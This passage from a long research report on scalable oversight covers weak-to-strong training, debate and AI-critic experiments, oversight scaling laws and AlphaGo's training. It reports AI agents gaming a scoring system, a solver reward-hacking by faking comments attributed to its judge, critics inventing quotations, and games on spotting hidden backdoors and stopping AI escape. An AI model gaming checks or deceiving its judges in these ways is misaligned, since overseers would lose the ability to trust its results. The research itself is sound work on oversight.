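| AIME mathematics problems | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The multiple-choice results show a weakness in PGR, which can be high even without supervision. The student was already 26.8 points better than its supervisor before it was trained on any labels. By the usual formula, that is a PGR of 26.8 / 34.4, or 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a stricter measure that starts from the untrained student's performance. On that measure, unfiltered labels gave 87% of the improvement that true labels gave.

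Trusted labels beat true ones in chess mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. The student with true labels had learned from puzzles picked at random. About 5% of the trusted labels differed from the official answers. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced those labels with the official moves, the student still scored 43.6%. Some of the moves marked wrong were also good, according to Stockfish.

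The gains grew when each student taught the next larger one, with a filter at every step. The final student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, although the first supervisor solved 6.9%. The method worked less well with the OLMo family, where the largest student reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with true ones.

The filter needs a source of true answers. After training on one set of multiple-choice questions, it worked on another, but it did much worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. It also reads the supervisor's internal activity, which nobody can do in the same way with a human approver.

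Agreement between supervisors is easier to observe. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) sorted labels for steps of biological reasoning by whether several AI judges and automatic tests agreed about each step, and whether they agreed about the 20 most similar steps. Training could then give more weight to the reliable groups. A developer could do the same with a panel of human raters, though this would keep any misconception the raters share. The supervisors in this study also had an advantage, since most of the judging methods used the correct final answer to help assess the steps.

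### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

An approver may judge easy work reliably but hard work badly. A developer could then train the model only on easy work, where the approver's labels contain few errors to copy, and hope that the model's skill carries over to hard work.

Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. The ratings measure difficulty, based on how often people solve each puzzle. The models improved overall on the full range of test puzzles, even when trained only on those rated up to 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

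On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test, though adding harder examples generally helped. An example's difficulty was defined by the size of the smallest model that could answer it consistently, but what is easy for a small model may not be easy for a person. When GPT-4 rated difficulty instead, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples generalized very well, but GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when they weren't.

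Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide a more recent example in mathematics. They trained a filter to recognise correct answers on MATH, a set of relatively easy problems, then used it to choose which of the supervisor's labels on Omni-MATH to trust. Training on those labels raised the student's score on problems from AIME, an American competition, from 18.9% to 26.6%, even though the supervisor could solve only 4.3% of the AIME problems. This suggests that a supervisor can help train a system for problems well beyond the supervisor's own ability. However, the student was already much better than the supervisor, and mathematics has answers that the researchers could use to train the filter.

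### AI agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak supervisor. The supervisor was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the strong model had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the performance gap between weak and strong models.

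Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate better replies from worse ones, and gave more weight to weak labels that fitted the pattern. It also rewarded the student for judging a pair of replies the same way in either order. For example, if the student gave reply A a 70% chance of beating B, it should give B a 30% chance when the order was reversed.

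The agents never saw the true answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn their score. Some discovered true labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. But even agents that didn't game the task used the scores to decide which ideas to pursue.

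The true answers were therefore an external check on the method, though not on each of the student's answers. The score of 0.97 is good evidence that the student already had almost all the knowledge it needed and that some method could bring it out. It is much weaker evidence that developers could find that method using only an approver's opinion.

Results on new tasks are more informative. The best method reached 0.94 in judging mathematics and 0.47 in judging code. The code test included harder problems than the training set, and 0.47 was still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Another method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results for code worse. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, gained half a point from one of the methods, which could have been chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that a better way of drawing out the larger model's opinions might have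 worked.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on tests of behaviour such as deception and flattery, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used automated audits to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the experiment didn't test learning from a weaker model's labels. But it shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one when the weaker model has a useful measure of success.

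### Whether small models are good substitutes for people

Burns and colleagues raise two objections to their own experiment. A small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's, and a large model trained on human writing has had a great deal of practice predicting what people think. The large model might therefore copy a human supervisor's mistakes much more readily than it copied a small model's. The test that included the supervisor's opinion in the question shows how badly this could turn out.

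The best available reply is that students don't have to copy everything they can predict. The confidence method reduced copying on ordinary tasks and helped in some tests with easily learned mistakes, but it recovered almost nothing when copying was trivial. Larger students copied less, but this is only limited reassurance because they had no special experience of their supervisors. The objection therefore still stands for human approvers.

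The other objection is that the strong models may have already learned the answers in pre-training. GPT-4 had almost certainly read simple science questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers. The largest models could also do many of the tasks nearly as well with five examples in a prompt as they could after full training, which suggests that their knowledge was easy to bring out. An ability beyond any person's would not appear in human writing, so it might be harder to bring out with weak labels.

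The picture experiment was partly meant to address this. The strong vision models had learned from images alone, without labels, and recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. So weak labels can bring out knowledge that nobody had spelled out for the model. But people can see for themselves that two pictures both show a dog, and a model may pick out such groups more easily than it finds the flaw in a plan that looks good to every expert.

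Practice against external checks can also produce abilities that nobody wrote down. Such abilities would be a good test of whether weak labels can bring out more than human knowledge, but the experiments with base models didn't include them.

### An experiment with human supervisors

Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models. A more demanding version would have adults who know little about a subject supervise a frontier model, for example by labelling medical cases. Researchers would first train the model on a separate set of the adults' answers until it could predict their mistakes well. Students supervised by small models had an advantage because they found those models' errors hard to learn, and this training would remove it.

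The researchers would then train copies of the student on increasing numbers of the beginners' labels and compare each copy with the original student and with a copy trained on the correct answers. The most useful questions would be those that nearly all the beginners got wrong in the same way. If the student kept answering these correctly as the number of labels grew, it would have avoided a human error that it was able to copy. If its accuracy on them fell while its overall score rose, it would be learning the beginners' misconceptions along with the task.

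To deal with the objection about pre-training, the researchers should include some cases whose outcomes nobody knew when the model was trained, such as clinical trials still under way. They could also use the trained student as a reward model and optimise another system against it, to find out how often the student overrates strange answers.

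## Do debate and AI assistance make judges more accurate?

A strong model can't copy a mistake that its approver doesn't make, so amplification and debate are meant to reduce mistakes by giving the approver AI help. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people and weaker AI models judge more accurately with such help.

### Sandwiching

These tests need questions that the judge can't answer alone but someone else can, so that her verdicts can be checked. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written, and then the experts mark the results. For example,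 people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both medical journals and a lot of unreliable text, and doctors would then check the advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story that usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, the first group got 57% right and the second got 49%. With the model, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they did without help, and about 10 points higher than the model alone.

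The experiment had results from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they didn't lack the knowledge or skill that the model was supposed to provide. The model often made mistakes, but nobody had instructed or trained it to defend them.

### Missing information and missing skill

Most early experiments on debate made judges less competent than the debaters by hiding a text from them, which is easy to do. These judges were like a juror who hasn't seen the security footage and may reach the right verdict once someone plays it. A person supervising a far more capable AI would often be more like a juror who can't follow the statistics of a DNA match and gains much less from reading the laboratory report again.

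Researchers compare debate with giving the judge no help and with giving her a single adviser, a set-up they call consultancy. They usually assign the adviser an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. This imitates a chatbot whose users can't tell its true answers from its false ones. It is also an easy baseline to beat, because most advisers argue for the wrong answer less than half the time.

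### Debates about a hidden story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Most of their debaters were on New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote, on average 3.5% of the story.

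Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with a single human adviser. Before hearing any arguments, they nearly always put each answer's chance of being right close to 50%. Debates were about a third shorter than sessions with an adviser.

Michael and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence. If a judge gave the correct answer a probability p and asked for t further rounds, her score was

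log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The average score was −0.89 after debates but −1.24 with a human adviser. Judges with an adviser were right much more often than a coin toss, but they averaged below −1 because they asked for more rounds and because confident mistakes lowered the score heavily.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% with an adviser, so debate had no advantage. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers. Debate may therefore matter more as AI gets better at deceiving people.

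However, better debaters would not remove every error. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, but in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument (some debates had both problems).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in both studies.

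| Study and debaters | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | About 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | About 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

People who had read the stories scored at least 89% on such questions, so human judges did almost as well after a debate as they would have by reading the stories.

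Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was, without using the correct answers to do so. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, because the arguments for correct answers improved more than the arguments for wrong ones, but a more persuasive single adviser made the judge less accurate. This matters for training on approval, which rewards a system for being persuasive.

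The result for advisers may be partly due to a judge that was too easily persuaded. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge accepted a single adviser's answer about 90% of the time. A follow-up experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), therefore used a judge trained to give realistic probabilities, and trained a language model to win debates against copies of itself. The judge still became more accurate as the debaters improved. No other method in the experiment showed a significant gain of this kind.

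All these debates depended on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Quotations can't prove some claims, such as that a business plan will work.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of disadvantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. AI models debated questions from nine sets, and AI models of equal or lower ability judged the debates. In three sets, the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything but could be worse at working out the answer.

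Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser on every task. When the article was hidden, judges with debate were also more accurate than judges with no help, but no more accurate than judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, weaker judges did only slightly better with debate than with no help, or no better. A debater can quote information the judge is missing, but a judge who lacks the skill to solve a problem may also be unable to tell which debater's reasoning is sound.

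The researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was as likely to believe a wrong choice as a right one, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but it also rejected a few more right ones.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges had little practice judging debates, since developers mostly train language models to answer questions directly. Nobody had trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts either, though the theory behind debate assumes such training.

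### AI critics

An AI critic can also help judges without a full debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by Nat McAleese and colleagues, found that criticism written by a language model helps people find mistakes in code that a model wrote. But the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Another copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, they also tested the judge with arguments from the proposer alone.

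The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so calling everything right earns a poor score.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by proposer | Solved alone by judge | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
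| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairs where the judge became more accurate, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For instance, a judge might run the critic's counterexample through the program by hand. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge began to summarise the arguments instead of checking them. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

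Where critics helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument almost never changed the verdict. The experiment only measured the accuracy of the judges' labels and didn't train a model on them.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human approver. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model tried to solve hard mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes that called the answer right. In the debate version, a critic tried to show that the solution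 was wrong and received a reward of 1 − r. The same model learned both roles, while the judge was not trained.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, and the solver began slightly below this. The solver peaked at 72.6% when trained on the judge's verdicts alone. It reached 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the correct answers as its reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts alone and training on correct answers.

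Even without a critic, the system learned to solve more problems than its judge could. But its accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments falsely attributed to the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is probably more useful than the extra two points.

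The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long criticisms. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Although the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so by the end of training because it was rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained on debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

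The team then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy recovered almost to the level achieved with the normal judge and a single criticism. Replies can therefore matter in training, even though they added little when Elasky and colleagues only collected labels.

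A further test suggests that the judge limited the critic's improvement. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A system that can identify a wrong solution may therefore still struggle to persuade a weaker judge that the solution is wrong.

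### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Few people have a prior opinion about an obscure science fiction story, but approvers often have opinions about the work they judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with research, when it in fact restricted an existing market. About half of the participants started with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one.

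Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Other participants read a debate about one statement and then judged a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but the 58.4% wasn't a statistically significant improvement on chance. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit of debate carried over to related statements, because the result was close to the 57.6% for statements that were debated directly. The true difference between the two could plausibly be anything from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data don't show whether the benefit carried over.

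Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before participants talked and 62.2% after.

The AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these models had probably already learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little and could lead them to abandon a correct answer.

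An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser. Among people who started with mainstream views, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

### How oversight fails as the gap grows

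Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how much a growing difference in ability would hurt an overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has a skill rating, E_G or E_H, like a chess player's:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

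If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard has a 9% chance of winning.

A more capable model isn't always better at a particular game. In the researchers' model, skill is flat until general ability reaches a threshold g₁, rises in a straight line up to a second threshold g₂, and is flat after that. Between the thresholds,

skill = E₁ + α × (g − g₁)

Here g is general ability, E₁ is the lowest skill level, and α is how much skill each point of ability adds. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses are both above g₂, so more general ability would not make either of them play better.

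Engels and colleagues measured these lines by having language models play four games against each other. They then estimated the chance of overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
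| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins those other games.

These estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which each trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. Christiano similarly hoped to use each assistant to help judge the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

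Suppose that a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both, and that the target is 1,200 points more capable than the first Guard. If the first Guard oversees the target directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If oversight is split into three stages of 400 points, the Guard is 400 points ahead in each, so it has a 91% chance of winning each stage and a 75% chance of winning all three. The chance of winning every stage is highest with seven smaller stages, at 83%. With more than seven, the extra opportunities to fail outweigh the benefit of easier stages.

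If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability and the target is 400 points ahead, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one stage but only 6% of the time with two. In this model, working in stages helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight when both sides are equally capable.

The percentages are rough. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer, so the scale itself depends on human approval. They instructed models to deceive instead of training them to do it well. They also treated the stages as independent, although mistakes in one could carry over to the next.

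### Judging a system far above one's own ability

No study here shows a judge reliably supervising a system much more capable than the judge. The people who judged debates about stories could have answered most of the questions themselves after half an hour of reading. Carro's participants had a real disadvantage in knowledge, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate.

The test with Gemini 3 Flash as judge comes closest to showing that assistance helps a judge evaluate a more capable model. A critic helped it judge solutions from a model that could solve five times as many puzzles as it could. But nobody had trained that critic to win, and a judge can check a solution against the puzzle's worked examples. The 2026 experiment did include training against the judge, but the solver's best score with a critic was only eight points above the judge's own.

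A stronger test would combine a large difference in skill with debaters trained to win. Mathematics would be a good starting point, because a proof checker can supply the right verdict even when no expert knows it. School pupils, undergraduates and professional mathematicians could judge proofs written in ordinary language, half of which would contain a serious error. Researchers would give some judges no help, some a critic, some a single adviser and some a debate. They would then train the AI systems on each group's verdicts for a long time, without using the proof checker to decide when to stop.

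If the pupils' verdicts stayed nearly as accurate as the mathematicians' throughout training, debate would have made up for a real lack of skill. If the pupils' accuracy rose at first and then fell, the debaters would have learned to exploit them. Every step of a proof is either valid or not, so the researchers should then repeat the test on something less exact, such as forecasting the results of clinical trials.

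## How game programs passed their human teachers, and where the method carries over

Developers can use a proof checker to detect when training on human verdicts has gone wrong. They can also train a system directly on this kind of check. The best-documented cases are board games, where the rules determine who has won. The Go program AlphaGo began by copying human players and later beat the best of them. Its designers tested its parts separately, so we can estimate how much of its strength came from the people it copied.

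### How AlphaGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the four stages of building AlphaGo.

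AlphaGo's training started with imitation. Its policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, learned to predict the player's move in about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen before.

In the next stage, called self-play, a copy of this network played about 1.3 million games in one day against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, and no person judged any of the moves. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network, which had learned by imitation.

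In the third stage, a value network learned to predict the winner from a position. The researchers first trained it on human games, but it memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network had few separate results to learn from. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each.

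Finally, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. It used the imitation network to guide which moves to explore. It judged the positions it reached by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout, in which a faster, cruder network played the game to its end.

The table gives Elo ratings for several versions. A lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

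| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with quick playouts, neither main network | 1,457 |
| Search with the imitation and value networks, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with the imitation network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Search with all of these | 2,890 |
| The same, on many machines | 3,140 |

In October 2015, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines won 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion, who was rated 2,908. The following March, a later version won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

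The imitation network alone was probably weaker than its teachers, who all held at least the amateur rank of 6 dan. Crazy Stone, a commercial program with that rank, had a rating of 1,929. The chess models in *Transcendence* did beat the players they imitated, but those players were much weaker and their mistakes were probably more random.

### AlphaGo Zero

A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program without the human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing at random. A single network produced both the move probabilities, p, and a value, v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

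The most important change was to use search during training as well as during matches. The program learned like this:

1. Start with a network whose parameters are random.
2. Have the program play against itself. In each position, run a search guided by the current network, and choose a move according to the search's preferences, π.
3. When the game ends, apply the rules to find the winner. For each position in the game, record z = +1 if the player to move went on to win and z = −1 if that player lost.
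4. Train the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. Return to step 2 with the new network.

Step 4 minimises this quantity, in which the sum runs over all legal moves a:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

A further small term discourages very large parameters.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method and called it expert iteration. A slow, strong search serves as the expert, and a fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it. Imitation alone would normally take the apprentice only to about the expert's level, but here the improved apprentice guides the next search, so the expert gets better too.

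Their experiments with Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, show how large this effect can be. They trained an apprentice to copy a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice became about as good as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the search used this apprentice to choose which moves to examine, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without any search, beat earlier versions of the search.

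### One position worked through

A search in AlphaGo Zero consists of many simulations. Each starts from the current position and picks the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far for the move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves with a high P, but it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

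Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and an untried move has a Q of 0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that any given move leads to the same value every time it is tried.

| Move | Network's probability | Value found by the search | Visits after 7 simulations | Visits after 20 simulations | New target for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.2 | 3 | 3 | 15% |
| B | 30% | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
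| C | 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 13 | 65% |

The search tries A first because the network ranks it highest, but A turns out to be slightly bad. The search then splits its simulations between A and B. By the eighth simulation, the second term for those moves has shrunk enough that C, still untried, scores 0.265 against 0.259 for B. The search tries C, gets a value of 0.6, and keeps returning to it.

Training then moves the network's probability for C from 10% towards 65%. The next time the program meets a similar position, it considers C from the start and can use its simulations to explore what happens afterwards. If the program wins a game in which v was 0.1, training also raises v, because z was 1. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

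The search could correct the network's preference for A only because there was a basis for valuing C at 0.6. That value came from the network's predictions of who would win, which the network had learned to make from the results of earlier games.

### Predicting experts and beating them

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. On professional games that neither network had seen, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training.

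A system can therefore be worse at predicting experts' moves because it plays better than they do. Where the two disagree, some of their moves may be equally good, but the difference in playing strength shows that some of the experts' moves were mistakes. A larger network that trained for 40 days was even stronger and predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves, so some further progress brought it closer to expert play.

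The program's openings followed a similar path. After 47 hours, its favourite corner sequence was one that professionals often play, but it later preferred a variation they had not known. It also learned to read "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late. A human trainer would probably have marked it down for failing to read ladders, and perhaps for the unfamiliar corner sequence too.

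### Imitation, search and the game result

Imitation gave AlphaGo a useful start, but AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can surpass people without it. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and included features designed by people. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, although the two programs differed in more than their use of human games.

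The 40-day network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its preferred move without looking ahead, and search raised that to 5,185. Even without search, it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 in the same comparison. Training had put much of what earlier searches discovered into the network.

But search needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones. Both programs got this from game results, either directly through playouts or through a network that had learned to predict results. Game results can also improve play without search. The self-play network in the 2016 program beat the imitator 80% of the time, a lead of about 240 Elo points. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that expert iteration learned faster and more steadily than a method that used results without search.

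So the external check is what let the programs play better than their teachers, and search let them benefit much more from it. Without the check, a longer search would only have been better at finding moves that a person or a network rated as good.

### If human approval scored the positions

Suppose a human approver now supplies the values in the worked position. She agrees with the values for A and B, but C looks clumsy to her, so she gives it −0.3 instead of 0.6. The search still tries C on the eighth simulation. After 20 simulations, it has tried A six times, B 13 times and C only that once. The network's new target probability is 65% for B and 5% for C, half of C's starting probability.

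Repeating the loop would not correct this. If AlphaGo Zero's network undervalues C, players will sometimes still choose C and win, and training on those results will raise its value. If the target is the approver's rating instead, every visit to C trains the network toward −0.3 again. At best, the program would become perfect at reaching positions that she rates highly, which is a different goal from winning.

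Such a program could still beat her at Go or chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula people wrote by hand. The formula was a rough summary of human judgement, but the computer applied it to an enormous number of positions many moves ahead. A person may misjudge a move and still recognise five moves later that she is a queen down, and search can use the later judgement to correct the earlier one.

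A program that combines a person's judgement with search can therefore play better than that person does unaided. How much better depends on whether the search reaches positions the person can judge before it runs out of time. In chess, it often reached them. Silver and colleagues note that the same style of search had not been effective in Go, largely because Go positions are so hard to evaluate.

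If the approver scored only finished games of Go and counted the territory correctly, her approval would match the result, and the program could learn as AlphaGo Zero did. If she scored mid-game positions, a stronger search would also get better at finding the ones she overrates. If a reward model replaced her, the search would find positions that the model scores highly but that she would never have approved of, as Karpathy expects.

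### Why iterated amplification is different

Iterated amplification has the same two-part structure. A person helped by copies of a model produces better answers than the model can give alone, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe their method as closely related to expert iteration, but without an external reward.

AlphaGo Zero's loss has one term for imitating the search and another for predicting the winner. Amplification has only an imitation term, so its training includes no reward that could correct a person's mistakes. If a person underestimates how many people will use a new tram line because she forgot about tourists, the model learns her estimate. Copies of the model then supply that estimate when she answers larger questions.

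DeepMind's researchers could also measure whether each round of training had helped. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. With amplification, however, someone has to judge whether a new round gives better advice about trams, which is the task the person found difficult.

A smaller difference between the two processes is how they look ahead. AlphaGo Zero can use the rules of Go to work out exactly what position will follow a move, but a person who splits a question into parts has no guarantee that the parts cover everything that matters.

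### Mathematics as a checkable task

The game programs needed exact rules for what each move does and a definite score at the end. In Go, the usual human rules can leave a game undecided if it stops before the boundaries of each territory are clear, so people chose a stricter set, called Tromp–Taylor, to train AlphaGo Zero. Chess and shogi also have exact rules, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended a similar method to both in a program called AlphaZero.

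Mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

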